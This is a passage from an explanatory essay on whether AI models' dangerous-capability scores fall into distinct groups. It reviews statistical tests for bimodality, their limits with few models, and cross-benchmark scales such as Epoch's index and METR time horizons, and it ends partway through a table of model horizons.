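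*A comment on priors for Bayesian occupancy models* (Northrup and Gerber, 2018) describes this problem in ecologists' estimates of the chance that a species lives at a given site. Many ecologists start with a very wide normal curve on the ability-like scale, intended as a neutral assumption. Once converted to probabilities, it becomes a strong assumption that the species is almost certainly absent or almost certainly present. In simulations where the true chance was 90%, the widest curves produced estimates with a spurious second peak near 100%.

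### What a change of scale leaves alone

The logistic transform is an order-preserving stretch, a change of scale that never alters which of two models ranks higher. Such stretches can add or remove peaks. For example, if a distribution is continuous and has no gap, replacing each model's score with the percentage of models it outscores makes the distribution flat, because a tenth of the models then fall in each tenth of the scale. A second stretch can turn the flat distribution into any other shape, with one peak or several.

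The claim that "capability is bimodal" is therefore incomplete until someone names the scale, and it is informative only if the scale's units are meaningful. Dollars of damage would be meaningful units, since a dollar is the same amount at every point on the scale. Benchmark points often lack this property, because going from 40 to 50 may take a very different improvement from going from 80 to 90. The units of broader capability scales depend on assumptions about the underlying tests.

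Political scientists have the same difficulty when they ask whether voters are polarized. *Time is Knowledge* (2024), a paper on survey response times, repeats the warning that answers which only rank people cannot show whether the distribution of their underlying attitudes has one peak or two. Response times give some extra information about how strongly people feel, but the paper shows that the same data can still yield one peak or several, depending on the assumed relation between speed and strength of feeling.

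Gaps depend less on the choice of scale. If no model lies between A and B on one scale, none lies between them after any rescaling that preserves order. The gap's width can change, however, which limits what we can learn from a gap in a short list of models. Any list has a gap between each model and the next, and a suitable choice of scale can make any one of them look enormous. A gap becomes informative when developers keep releasing models and none of them lands in it.

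Gaps near the top of a list are especially weak evidence of separate groups. The statistician DasGupta, in a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, notes that the world's three longest bridges are on average 40 miles longer than the fourth. He lists heavy tails, a mixture and bimodality as possible explanations for such outliers. Heavy tails alone would be enough to produce them. If every doubling of length halved the number of bridges at least that long, there would be a 50% chance that the longest bridge was more than twice as long as the second longest, however many bridges there were. A model far ahead of the others may likewise be just the top end of one smooth distribution.

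Stretching the scale also doesn't change whether a set of models is a mixture of groups, because each model stays in the same group. Men and women remain two groups whether we measure height in inches or on a scale that gives the distribution of heights five peaks. So the shape of a plot can't show by itself that dangerous models are a distinct kind.

### Categories and dimensions

Psychologists have long argued over whether conditions such as depression are categories that a person is either in or out of, or regions of a dimension along which everyone varies. *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions* (De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, 2005) gives criteria for each. A grouping is category-like if its members are alike and differ in kind from the members of other groups, and dimension-like if its members vary among themselves and differ from outsiders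 only in degree.

By this standard, a capability threshold alone creates a dimension-like grouping. If the threshold is 50, the models above it might score anywhere from 51 to 99, and a model at 51 has far more in common with one at 49 than with one at 99. The models above the threshold would form a category only if they shared something that the models below it lack.

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, describe two ways a diagnosis can pick out a real category. If doctors define it by symptoms, a "zone of rarity" with few or no cases must separate it from health and from neighboring conditions. The two sexes, for example, are valid categories even though a few people have intermediate biological traits. Alternatively, doctors can define the diagnosis by something more fundamental than symptoms, such as the extra chromosome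 in Down's syndrome, provided that this feature clearly differs in kind from what underlies similar conditions.

*A reappraisal of Kendell and Jablensky's account of validity* (Fellowes, 2016) describes this account as allowing us to infer a specific biological cause from either finding. For models, inferring a specific cause from a zone of rarity looks risky. The models in the bottom row of the table have a zone of rarity in the middle of their scores, caused only by the shape of the logistic curve. Finding an analogue of the extra chromosome would be much better evidence of a specific cause.

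*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes sets of 80 small language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. One task was to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammar and one on word order, and the researchers tested the models on sentences where the rules gave different answers. Among six-layer models, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, as one would expect if each model had learned one rule or the other. Most three-layer models scored around 70%, and the researchers think they were too small to learn either rule properly.

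The six-layer models come close to being categories in De Boeck and colleagues' sense. The clusters also remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the percentage of correct answers with a continuous measure, the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. That rules out one artifact of scoring, though the new measure is only another scale. The two rules predict where the clusters should be, which is stronger evidence.

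A shared cause can also be trivial. In another experiment, the same researchers reset the last part of a 500-million-parameter model using 80 different seeds, and retrained each version on news text with some multiple-choice questions mixed in. When the questions made up a tenth of the data, one cluster of models scored close to 0% and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models in the lower cluster had not learned to answer in the required format. A line between the clusters would have marked a real difference, but one that had little to do with knowledge.

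*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten seeds for each size, and finds that abilities appear abruptly when a model learns the attention patterns that the task depends on. (An attention pattern determines which earlier words the model uses as it processes each new one.) If a dangerous capability depended on such a pattern, testers could look for the pattern itself instead of arguing about whether the scores had two peaks. They would expect models with the pattern to succeed on every test that needs it, and to lose the capability if someone disabled the pattern.

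But these models are tiny and the tasks are narrow. Planning a cyber attack or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol presumably draws on many learned pieces. Suppose there are 100, that a model has an even chance of having learned each one, and that its skill is the number it has learned. If it learns them independently, the number learned will average 50 across models, with a standard deviation of 5 and a single peak. The capability is then, for practical purposes, a dimension, even though each piece of it is a category. The picture in psychiatry seems similar. Kendell and Jablensky report growing evidence that many genes contribute to most of the major syndromes, and that some of those genes raise the risk of several syndromes at once.

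## Statistical tests for separate groups and their limits with few models

Suppose the scores of 30 models form two humps. Chance alone can produce humps in so small a sample, so they are weak evidence of separate groups until we know how often chance would produce them. A statistical test estimates this. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, for example that the distribution has one peak, and measures how far the scores depart from it. The *p-value* is the probability of a departure at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. A test's *power* is the probability that they will reject a false null hypothesis.

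Some tests for separate groups use the null hypothesis that the distribution has one peak, while others use the null hypothesis that the scores come from one normally distributed group. The results often disagree because two groups can combine into a distribution with one peak, and one skewed group can look like two normal ones.

### Testing for a second peak

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the standard test for a second peak. The test uses a cumulative curve, which shows the share of models at or below each score. If a distribution has one peak, this curve bends upward until the peak and downward after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the data's curve and the closest curve of that shape. *Z-Dip* (2025) explains that a computer finds the dip by fitting the highest upward-bending curve that stays below the data's curve and the lowest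 downward-bending curve that stays above it.

The dip can't exceed 1/4. It reaches that limit if, for example, half of the models score exactly 20 and half exactly 80. The data's cumulative curve then jumps from 0 to 0.5 at a score of 20, and from 0.5 to 1 at 80. The curve of a one-peaked distribution can jump at one of these scores, if its peak is there, but it must be continuous at the other. The closest it can get to the data there is to pass through the middle of the jump, 0.25 from either end.

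To get a p-value, the researcher compares the dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution because, in large samples, it is the one-peaked distribution most likely to produce a large dip by chance. False alarms are therefore often much rarer than the nominal 5%. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) tested samples of 1,000 points from ten one-peaked distributions at a nominal false alarm rate of 10%, and the dip test gave false alarms in at most 0.2% of samples. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied the dip test to 22,283 genes with a sample size of 200, and the test picked out only eight. A test with a true 5% error rate would pick out about 1,100 even if every gene had a single peak. Another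 index, used with its recommended cut-off, picked out 1,596.

Silverman's test, from 1981, has the same null hypothesis but works by smoothing. The researcher replaces each model's score with a small normal curve with standard deviation h and adds the curves together. A larger h gives a smoother total with fewer peaks. The critical bandwidth is the smallest h that leaves only one peak, and a large value suggests that the data really have more. For two models with scores of 40 and 70, the critical bandwidth is 15, because the peaks of two such curves merge when their centres are two standard deviations apart. *critband* (2026) describes how to get a p-value. The researcher draws many new samples from the smoothed, one-peaked curve, finds the critical bandwidth of each, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original. The same procedure can test for more than two peaks, or more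 than three.

The excess-mass test looks for places where models are unusually dense. Suppose half of the models are spread evenly between 20 and 30, and half between 70 and 80. An interval's score is the percentage of models it contains, minus a penalty of 1 percentage point for every point of the scale it covers. An interval from 20 to 30 contains 50% of the models and has a penalty of 10, so it scores 40. An interval from 20 to 80 contains all of them but has a penalty of 60, so it also scores 40. Using both short intervals, 20 to 30 and 70 to 80, gives a total of 80. Allowing a second interval therefore adds 40 percentage points, and no other penalty rate gives a larger gain, so the test statistic is 0.4. When the null hypothesis is a single peak, this statistic is always twice the dip, so agreement between the two tests is not independent confirmation. The software package *Multimode*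 (2018) uses this equality to speed up the calculation.

A rejection from any of these tests is evidence that the distribution has more than one peak on the scale used, but it does not show what caused the peaks. Even the number of peaks can depend on the method. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues revisit a well-known set of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, printed on a mixture of papers. In 1983 a researcher concluded from a histogram of the stamps' thickness that there were two kinds of paper. In 1988 others used Silverman's test and settled on seven, though they could not explain two of them. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues find four, using a new test that combines smoothing and excess mass.

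The bimodality coefficient is easier to calculate but less reliable. It uses only the number of scores n, their skewness g (how lopsided they are) and their excess kurtosis k (how heavy their tails are compared with a normal curve's):

BC = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Researchers take a coefficient above 5/9, the value for a flat distribution, as a sign of two peaks. But the numerator includes the squared skewness, g², so skewness alone can raise the coefficient past 5/9. Suppose scores s on a hard test range from 0 to 1 with density 4(1 − s)³, which falls steadily from a single peak at zero. The skewness is about 1.05 and the excess kurtosis about 0.70, so in a large sample the coefficient is 2.10/3.70, or about 0.57, which is above 5/9 even though the distribution has only one peak. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) give an example in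 which a skewed distribution with one peak gets a higher coefficient than a similar one with two. They add that the coefficient has no proper significance test because nobody can derive its probability distribution.

### Testing for two normal groups

Mixture tests compare how well two descriptions fit the scores. The one-group description is a normal curve with two parameters, its mean and standard deviation. The two-group description combines two normal curves and has five parameters: two means, two standard deviations and the share of models in one of the groups. The tests measure fit by likelihood, which is the probability density a description gives to the observed scores. The two-group description always fits at least as well because it includes the one-group description as a special case, so the researcher has to decide how much better it must fit to be preferred.

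The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, charges for each parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln n − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The description with the lower BIC is preferred. With 30 models, the three extra parameters add 3 × ln 30, or about 10.2, to the BIC of the two-group description. Two groups are therefore preferred only if they raise the log-likelihood by more than half of that, about 5.1, which makes the scores about 160 times as probable as they are under one group. AIC, a related criterion, adds only 2 per parameter, so the log-likelihood has to rise by only 3. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) reports that AIC classed nearly every distribution as bimodal in 1,760 simulations.

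BIC gives no p-value. For most pairs of nested descriptions, a researcher can get one from the ordinary likelihood-ratio test, which doubles the rise in log-likelihood and looks up the result in a chi-square table. This test assumes that the simpler description's parameters lie inside their possible range, not at its edge. Muthén points out in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling* that having one group corresponds to a share of zero for the other group, which is at the edge. The other group's mean and standard deviation also have no effect on the fit when its share is zero. The fitting program can then put the extra group wherever the scores happen to bunch, and the chi-square table does not account for this search.

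The parametric bootstrap replaces the table with simulation:

1. Fit one normal group and two normal groups to the 30 scores, and record the rise in log-likelihood.
2. Simulate 999 new sets of 30 scores from the fitted single group.
3. Fit one and two groups to each simulated set, and record each rise.
4. Count the simulated rises that are at least as large as the real one. If there are 20, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 2.1%.

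Researchers search each simulated set for chance bunching in the same way as the real data, so the comparison is fair. The likelihood can still grow without limit if the extra group is centred on a single model and its standard deviation shrinks toward zero. Researchers avoid this by setting a minimum standard deviation or by giving both groups the same standard deviation. Sharing it leaves four parameters and lowers the rise in log-likelihood required under BIC to ln 30, or 3.4.

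### One skewed group mistaken for two

The bootstrap corrects the p-value but keeps the null hypothesis of one normal group. If the data come from a single group that isn't normal, the researcher may reject that hypothesis and wrongly conclude that there are two groups. In 2003 the psychologists Bauer and Curran demonstrated this with growth mixture models, which sort people by how their measurements change over time. They generated skewed data from one population and found that models with several groups fit best, though the extra groups served only to fit the long tail. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a paper on animal ornaments, warns of the same error with single measurements and recommends the dip test as more conservative.

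In *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) simulated a single group of people, each measured five times, and recorded how often each method wrongly chose two groups.

| People | Method | Normal data | Mildly skewed | More skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | BIC | 35% | 68% | 32% |
| 50 | Bootstrap | 3% | 3% | 2% |
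| 800 | BIC | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 800 | Bootstrap | 3% | 14% | 41% |
| 3,200 | BIC | 0% | 86% | 100% |
| 3,200 | Bootstrap | 3% | 94% | 100% |

The bootstrap did well with 50 people, partly because the sample was too small to reveal the skew, but with 3,200 it failed almost every time. These rates would differ for single scores, but the mechanism would be the same. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues allowed each group to be skewed and heavy-tailed, BIC never chose a false second group. They did not check how often this more flexible method would miss a real one.

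Muthén, replying to Bauer and Curran, argued that researchers should also check whether the two-group description reproduces the data's skewness. When strongly skewed data came from a single group, this check rejected the two-group description every time with 600 people and about 70% of the time with 200. For mildly skewed data, even 600 people were too few. He also proposed checking whether the groups differ on something outside the analysis, such as whether their members later drop out of school. But he conceded that people high and low on a single continuous trait would also differ in such outcomes.

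### Taxometric methods

Psychologists have another set of methods, called taxometrics and begun by Paul Meehl, for separating categories from dimensions. These methods don't assume normal curves but require several measures of the same trait. In the one known as MAXCOV, the researcher ranks people by one measure, cuts the ranking into slices, and calculates the covariance of two other measures within each slice, that is, how strongly they rise and fall together. If there are two groups, and the measures are unrelated within each group, the covariance in a slice is

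p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

where p is the share of the slice that belongs to the higher group, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the groups' averages on the two measures. If both differences are 20 points, the covariance is 100 in a slice that is half and half, 36 in a slice that is nine-tenths one group, and 0 in a slice with only one group. Plotted across the slices, it forms a hump. For a dimension the plot is roughly flat.

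Researchers usually compare the plot with plots from simulated categorical and dimensional data. This comparison can provide evidence for a dimension, which failing to reject a null hypothesis cannot do. The method would be hard to use on AI models. Dividing 30 models into five slices leaves six in each, too few to estimate a covariance accurately. The method also assumes that the measures are uncorrelated within each group, but even among models of the same kind, those that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

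### How many models a test needs

Tests for a second peak usually miss it when there are only 30 or 50 models. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues simulated samples from several distributions that have two peaks. For two of these distributions, the table gives the percentage of samples in which each test detected more than one peak at the 5% level. In the first, half of the points form a narrow group and the rest form a wider group above it. In the second, 5% of the points lie far above the rest.

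| True distribution | Points | Dip test | Silverman | Silverman with Hall and York's correction | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 50 | 12% | 0% | 17% | 27% |
| Two halves | 200 | 49% | 3% | 91% | 75% |
| 95% and 5% | 50 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 6% |
| 95% and 5% | 200 | 0% | 37% | 100% | 28% |

The distribution with a small group far above the rest is what we might expect if a few models had reached dangerous capability levels. The dip test missed this group even with 200 points, because 5% of the data can move the cumulative curve only slightly. Silverman's test with Hall and York's correction did much better. The correction requires the researcher to specify the possible range of scores in advance, which is easy for a test scored from 0 to 100. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) describes Silverman's test as more powerful than the dip test in moderate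 to large samples, but in this table that is reliably true only with the correction.

Silverman's test can also detect groups that don't exist, because a few extreme scores can determine the critical bandwidth. When Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues added scattered points to two tight groups, the test found a nonexistent third peak in 29% of samples of 200, although its nominal error rate was 1%. One model scoring well above the others could have the same effect.

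The dip test needs many points because even well-separated groups produce only a small dip. Two equal normal groups three standard deviations apart have a true dip of only about 0.016, but with 200 points the observed dip must exceed 0.037 to be significant at the 5% level. This threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it rises to about 0.05 for 100 points and just under 0.1 for 30. Maechler's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the documentation of a widely available program, gives an example with 100 points in two groups this far apart and notes that the result is usually not significant. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* reports that with 31,000 points, the test detects two groups from a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations, not far above the theoretical minimum of 2.

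Mixture tests can find groups that share a peak, but they need large samples too. If two equal groups are three standard deviations apart, each model adds about 0.06 on average to the log-likelihood advantage of two groups over one. Thirty models add about 1.9, short of the 5.1 that BIC requires. Because the BIC penalty grows with the sample size, it takes about 115 models for the expected advantage to exceed it. With 30 models, the groups would have to be about four standard deviations apart. Fitting the extra parameters to noise raises these averages somewhat, so BIC may favor two groups with slightly fewer models, but because of noise rather than evidence of separate groups. In the growth data that Muthén discusses, with groups two standard deviations apart, a corrected likelihood-ratio test needed 1,000 people to reach acceptable power.

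### What goes wrong with AI models

No published study has turned up that applies these tests to dangerous-capability scores across different models, though one may exist. In the nearest example, Zhao and colleagues used the dip test on repeated training runs of one small language model. A study across models would have few data points, and it would also violate the tests' assumption that the data are independent draws from one fixed population.

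Models come in families, so their scores are not independent. A developer may release five versions of one base model, and other companies may retrain the same open weights or train on a rival's answers. Suppose 30 scores come from six families of five, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.9. For estimating an average, they contain about as much information as 30/(1 + 4 × 0.9), or 6.5, independent scores. If a test treats all 30 as independent, its p-value will be too small, and researchers will tend to mistake families for separate kinds of model. The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family. To use all the scores, researchers can resample whole families instead of single models. Neither remedy corrects for copying between companies, which can fill a real gap or create a clump just below the leader.

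Testers also choose which models to evaluate. Dangerous-capability tests are expensive, so testers have little reason to run them on models that everyone expects to fail. If they test the leading models and a few old ones for comparison, the middle of the scale will be empty whatever the true distribution is. If they test only the leaders, any lower group will be missing from the data. Further statistical analysis can't recover the scores of untested models. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing models before seeing any scores, using a rule such as every model above a certain size released in a given year, and by including models that seem uninteresting.

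Because models improve over time, pooling several years of scores can produce separate peaks that reflect only when the models were released. Suppose that scores rise by ten points a year, that each year's models have a standard deviation of five, and that the sample contains 15 models from 2024, 15 from 2026 and none from 2025. The two batches are 20 points apart, or four standard deviations, even though progress was steady. Steady releases can have the opposite effect, because the pooled scores of two distinct groups that both improve will overlap over time. The researcher can limit the comparison to models released within a few months of each other, which shrinks the sample further, or include release date and training compute as predictors in the mixture analysis. In Muthén's growth data, adding predictors greatly improved the power of the corrected likelihood-ratio test. But removing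 the trend changes the question to whether there are two kinds of model at a given time, and a gap in the raw scale that models crossed between 2024 and 2026 would no longer show.

Scores pile up at the floor and the ceiling of a test. A pile-up at both ends can look like two groups, and a pile-up at one end produces skew, which can make BIC, the bootstrap and the bimodality coefficient falsely indicate separate groups. If several models score exactly zero, a mixture program can fit an extremely narrow group to them and report a very large improvement in fit. Including tasks with a wider range of difficulty reduces the problem. If that isn't possible, the analysis should treat a zero as "too low to measure" or use estimates of latent ability instead of raw scores. If every model scores zero, no method can recover the differences between them.

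Short tests also measure each model imprecisely. If a model would solve half of all such tasks, its score on a test of 40 has a standard error of about eight percentage points, which is enough to blur a ten-point gap between two groups. The likely error is missing a group, and adding tasks reduces that risk.

### What a null result means

Failing to find two groups does not show that capability is continuous. In the simulations with two equal halves and 50 points, the dip test missed the second peak 88% of the time. It falsely detected a second peak in at most about 1% of samples from one-peaked distributions. If one peak and two peaks are considered equally likely before the test, a negative result lowers the probability of two peaks only from 50% to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.99), or 47%.

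A null result can be informative if the test had a good chance of finding the groups. When the peaks were more clearly separated, the dip test detected them 95% of the time with 100 points, and the same calculation would then reduce the probability of two peaks to about 5%. Researchers who report a null result should therefore also report the smallest separation their test would probably have detected, estimated by simulation with the actual number of models and families. For 30 independent models and BIC, that separation is around four standard deviations, so a finding of "no groups" would not rule out a difference larger than the one between men's and women's heights.

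## Scales that compare models and the spread of models along them

Finding gaps among models requires a scale that covers all of them. No single test does, because a model fails every task on a test that is too hard for it and passes nearly every task on one that is too easy. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models often have no test in common. To place models on one scale, researchers estimate each model's latent ability from whatever tests it has taken.

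### Joining tests into one scale

The method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. *Item response theory* gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is the test's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1. Model A solves 73% of the easy test and 27% of the hard test. By the formula, its ability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is two units harder. Model B has taken only the hard test and solved half of it, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. B is therefore one unit above A and should solve about 88% of the easy test. With many models and tests, the scores conflict slightly, so a computer finds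 the values that fit them best.

Ho and colleagues applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The research organization Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

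Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model at 150 should score 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. A steeper benchmark separates models near its difficulty better, but it covers a narrower range.

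The index's zero and the size of its points are conventions. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, the same models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 index points.

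The spacing is a convention too, though a less obvious one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a ten-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. But suppose we replace every ability and difficulty x with e^x, and call the new values A and D. The formula becomes

chance of success = A^a/(A^a + D^a)

and predicts exactly the same scores. Equal steps on the old scale are now equal ratios, so the same gap between two models looks wider the higher up it is. No test result could tell us which version is right. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the same objection by comparing the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100.

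### Reading a time horizon off a curve

The evaluator METR measures models in human working time, a unit that doesn't depend on the tests. A model's *time horizon* is how long a task takes humans when the model completes it with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

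ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Take a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = 7 and the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. When p is 80% the left side is 1.39, which gives a horizon of only 26 minutes.

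The curve falls gradually around the horizon, so this model should complete 65% of 64-minute tasks and 35% of 256-minute tasks. The 50% at the horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on an individual task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

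Minutes are easier to interpret than index points, but these times depend on who does the tasks and which tasks they do. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People start them with no background on the task, as a new contractor would, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. Some of the times are estimates. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

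The 50% level is another convention, and for some models the choice of level matters a great deal. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50% but about one hour at 80%. In a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, commenters noticed that the two horizons had long moved together and then diverged. One commenter suspected measurement noise in the 50% figure. On these estimates, a rule with a four-hour threshold would cover this model if it used the 50% horizon but not if it used the 80% horizon.

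People usually plot time horizons, the length of task a model can do, on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as the same distance. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether doublings are equally hard by estimating each task's difficulty for AI directly. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's curve is too simple to follow this flat stretch, so its published horizons, on a logarithmic scale, match Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates almost perfectly but match their corrected horizons less well. A gap between models in METR's figures is therefore better evidence of a gap in ability than of a gap in the length of task they can do.

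Scores on the Epoch index mostly match METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### Whether one dimension is enough

Both scales give each model a single number for ability, which makes sense only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those predicted from its single number. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

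These figures probably overstate how closely abilities are correlated, because nearly all abilities have improved over time. Suppose that two abilities each rise by 15 points a year, and that among models released on the same day they are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we pool models released evenly over three years, the two abilities will have a correlation of 0.87. That correlation is good evidence that both abilities improved, but it doesn't help us predict which of two current models is better at biology.

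Models of similar age differ in their strengths. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that combines images with text, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index. Stretching either scale would not remove this reversal, because stretching does not change the order of the models.

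Time horizons vary even more from one field to another. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, although its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in fields such as self-driving and computer use. In video understanding, the time a task takes humans barely predicted whether models succeeded. Results also differ between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgment. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

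### Biological and cyber ability

It is less clear how closely dangerous abilities follow general ability, because Epoch AI's domain indices cover mathematics and software engineering but not biology or cyber attack. Epoch AI also warns that a specialized model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained only on biological data could therefore look harmless on the general index.

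Biological tests mostly consist of questions about laboratory work, so they don't show how much a model would help someone doing that work. Anterola and colleagues judged the public evidence on biology too thin to support any numerical threshold. They were more hopeful about the evidence on cyberattacks, and called a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network the best available public proxy for a model's ability to carry out an intrusion by itself.

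Even on a range like that, how spread out the models appear depends on what the testers count. Suppose a model must complete each step before starting the next, gets one try at each, and has the same chance of success at every step.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
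| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The second model scores about twice as high as the first when steps are counted, but when only completed attacks are counted, both appear to fail and the last model is far ahead of them.

Exploit benchmarks test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on one of them, ExploitBench, as 100%. A stronger model couldn't score any higher, so ExploitBench can no longer measure how far apart the strongest models are.

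Developers may also hold back one ability on purpose. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of METR's tasks between two and four hours long. These were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in a skill with dangerous uses, though there were only six tasks, too few to confirm this. The post adds that a company could lengthen its model's measured time horizon by training it on such contests. If developers can suppress or boost cyber skill separately from other skills, a model's general score is a poor substitute for a cyber test.

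A general index is still useful for ruling models out, because a general-purpose model 30 points behind the leaders is unlikely to lead them in cyber attack. It can't rank the leaders on such a skill, because one model's scores can differ between fields by as much as the leaders differ on the index. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, six points above its software score, and the models now near the top of the general index also span six points.

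### A ladder at the top

In June 2026, ProPakistani reported index scores of 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Claude Fable 5. Lee's later figures add GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, Fable 5.1 at 164 and Astra at 166. The five scores rise in steps of one or two points, but the comparison is rough because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds new data. Headlines also favor record-setters, and a list of successive records will tend to look like a steady climb regardless of how other models score.

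The best models across the wider field were also close together in late 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, fell within about 0.2 units on their scale, or five index points.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, come from China and trail the leading models by some months. The leaders have gained about 15 index points a year since 2024, so a four-month lag would equal about five points. That places open-weight models slightly below the leaders, not in a separate group. Regulators who set a threshold between the closed leaders and the open-weight models would have to move it within the year.

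### Checking the largest gap

Every list has a largest gap, so it matters only if it is larger than chance would produce. If models fall at random along a range and divide it into n gaps, the largest gap is on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) times as wide as the average gap. The same sum gives the average life, in years, of the longest-lasting of n light bulbs that each last a year on average and fail at random, regardless of age. The first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average, the next after another 1/(n − 1), and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for an average of one more year. Random gaps vary around their average in the same way, so the largest of 12 gaps is on average about 3.1 times as wide as the average gap.

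*Time Horizon 1.1* lists horizons for 13 well-known models on METR's original tasks. The table gives the number of doublings between each model's horizon and that of the model above it.

| Model | Horizon in minutes | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 0.42 |
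| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 0.20 |
| o3 | 94 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4 | 109 | 0.21 |
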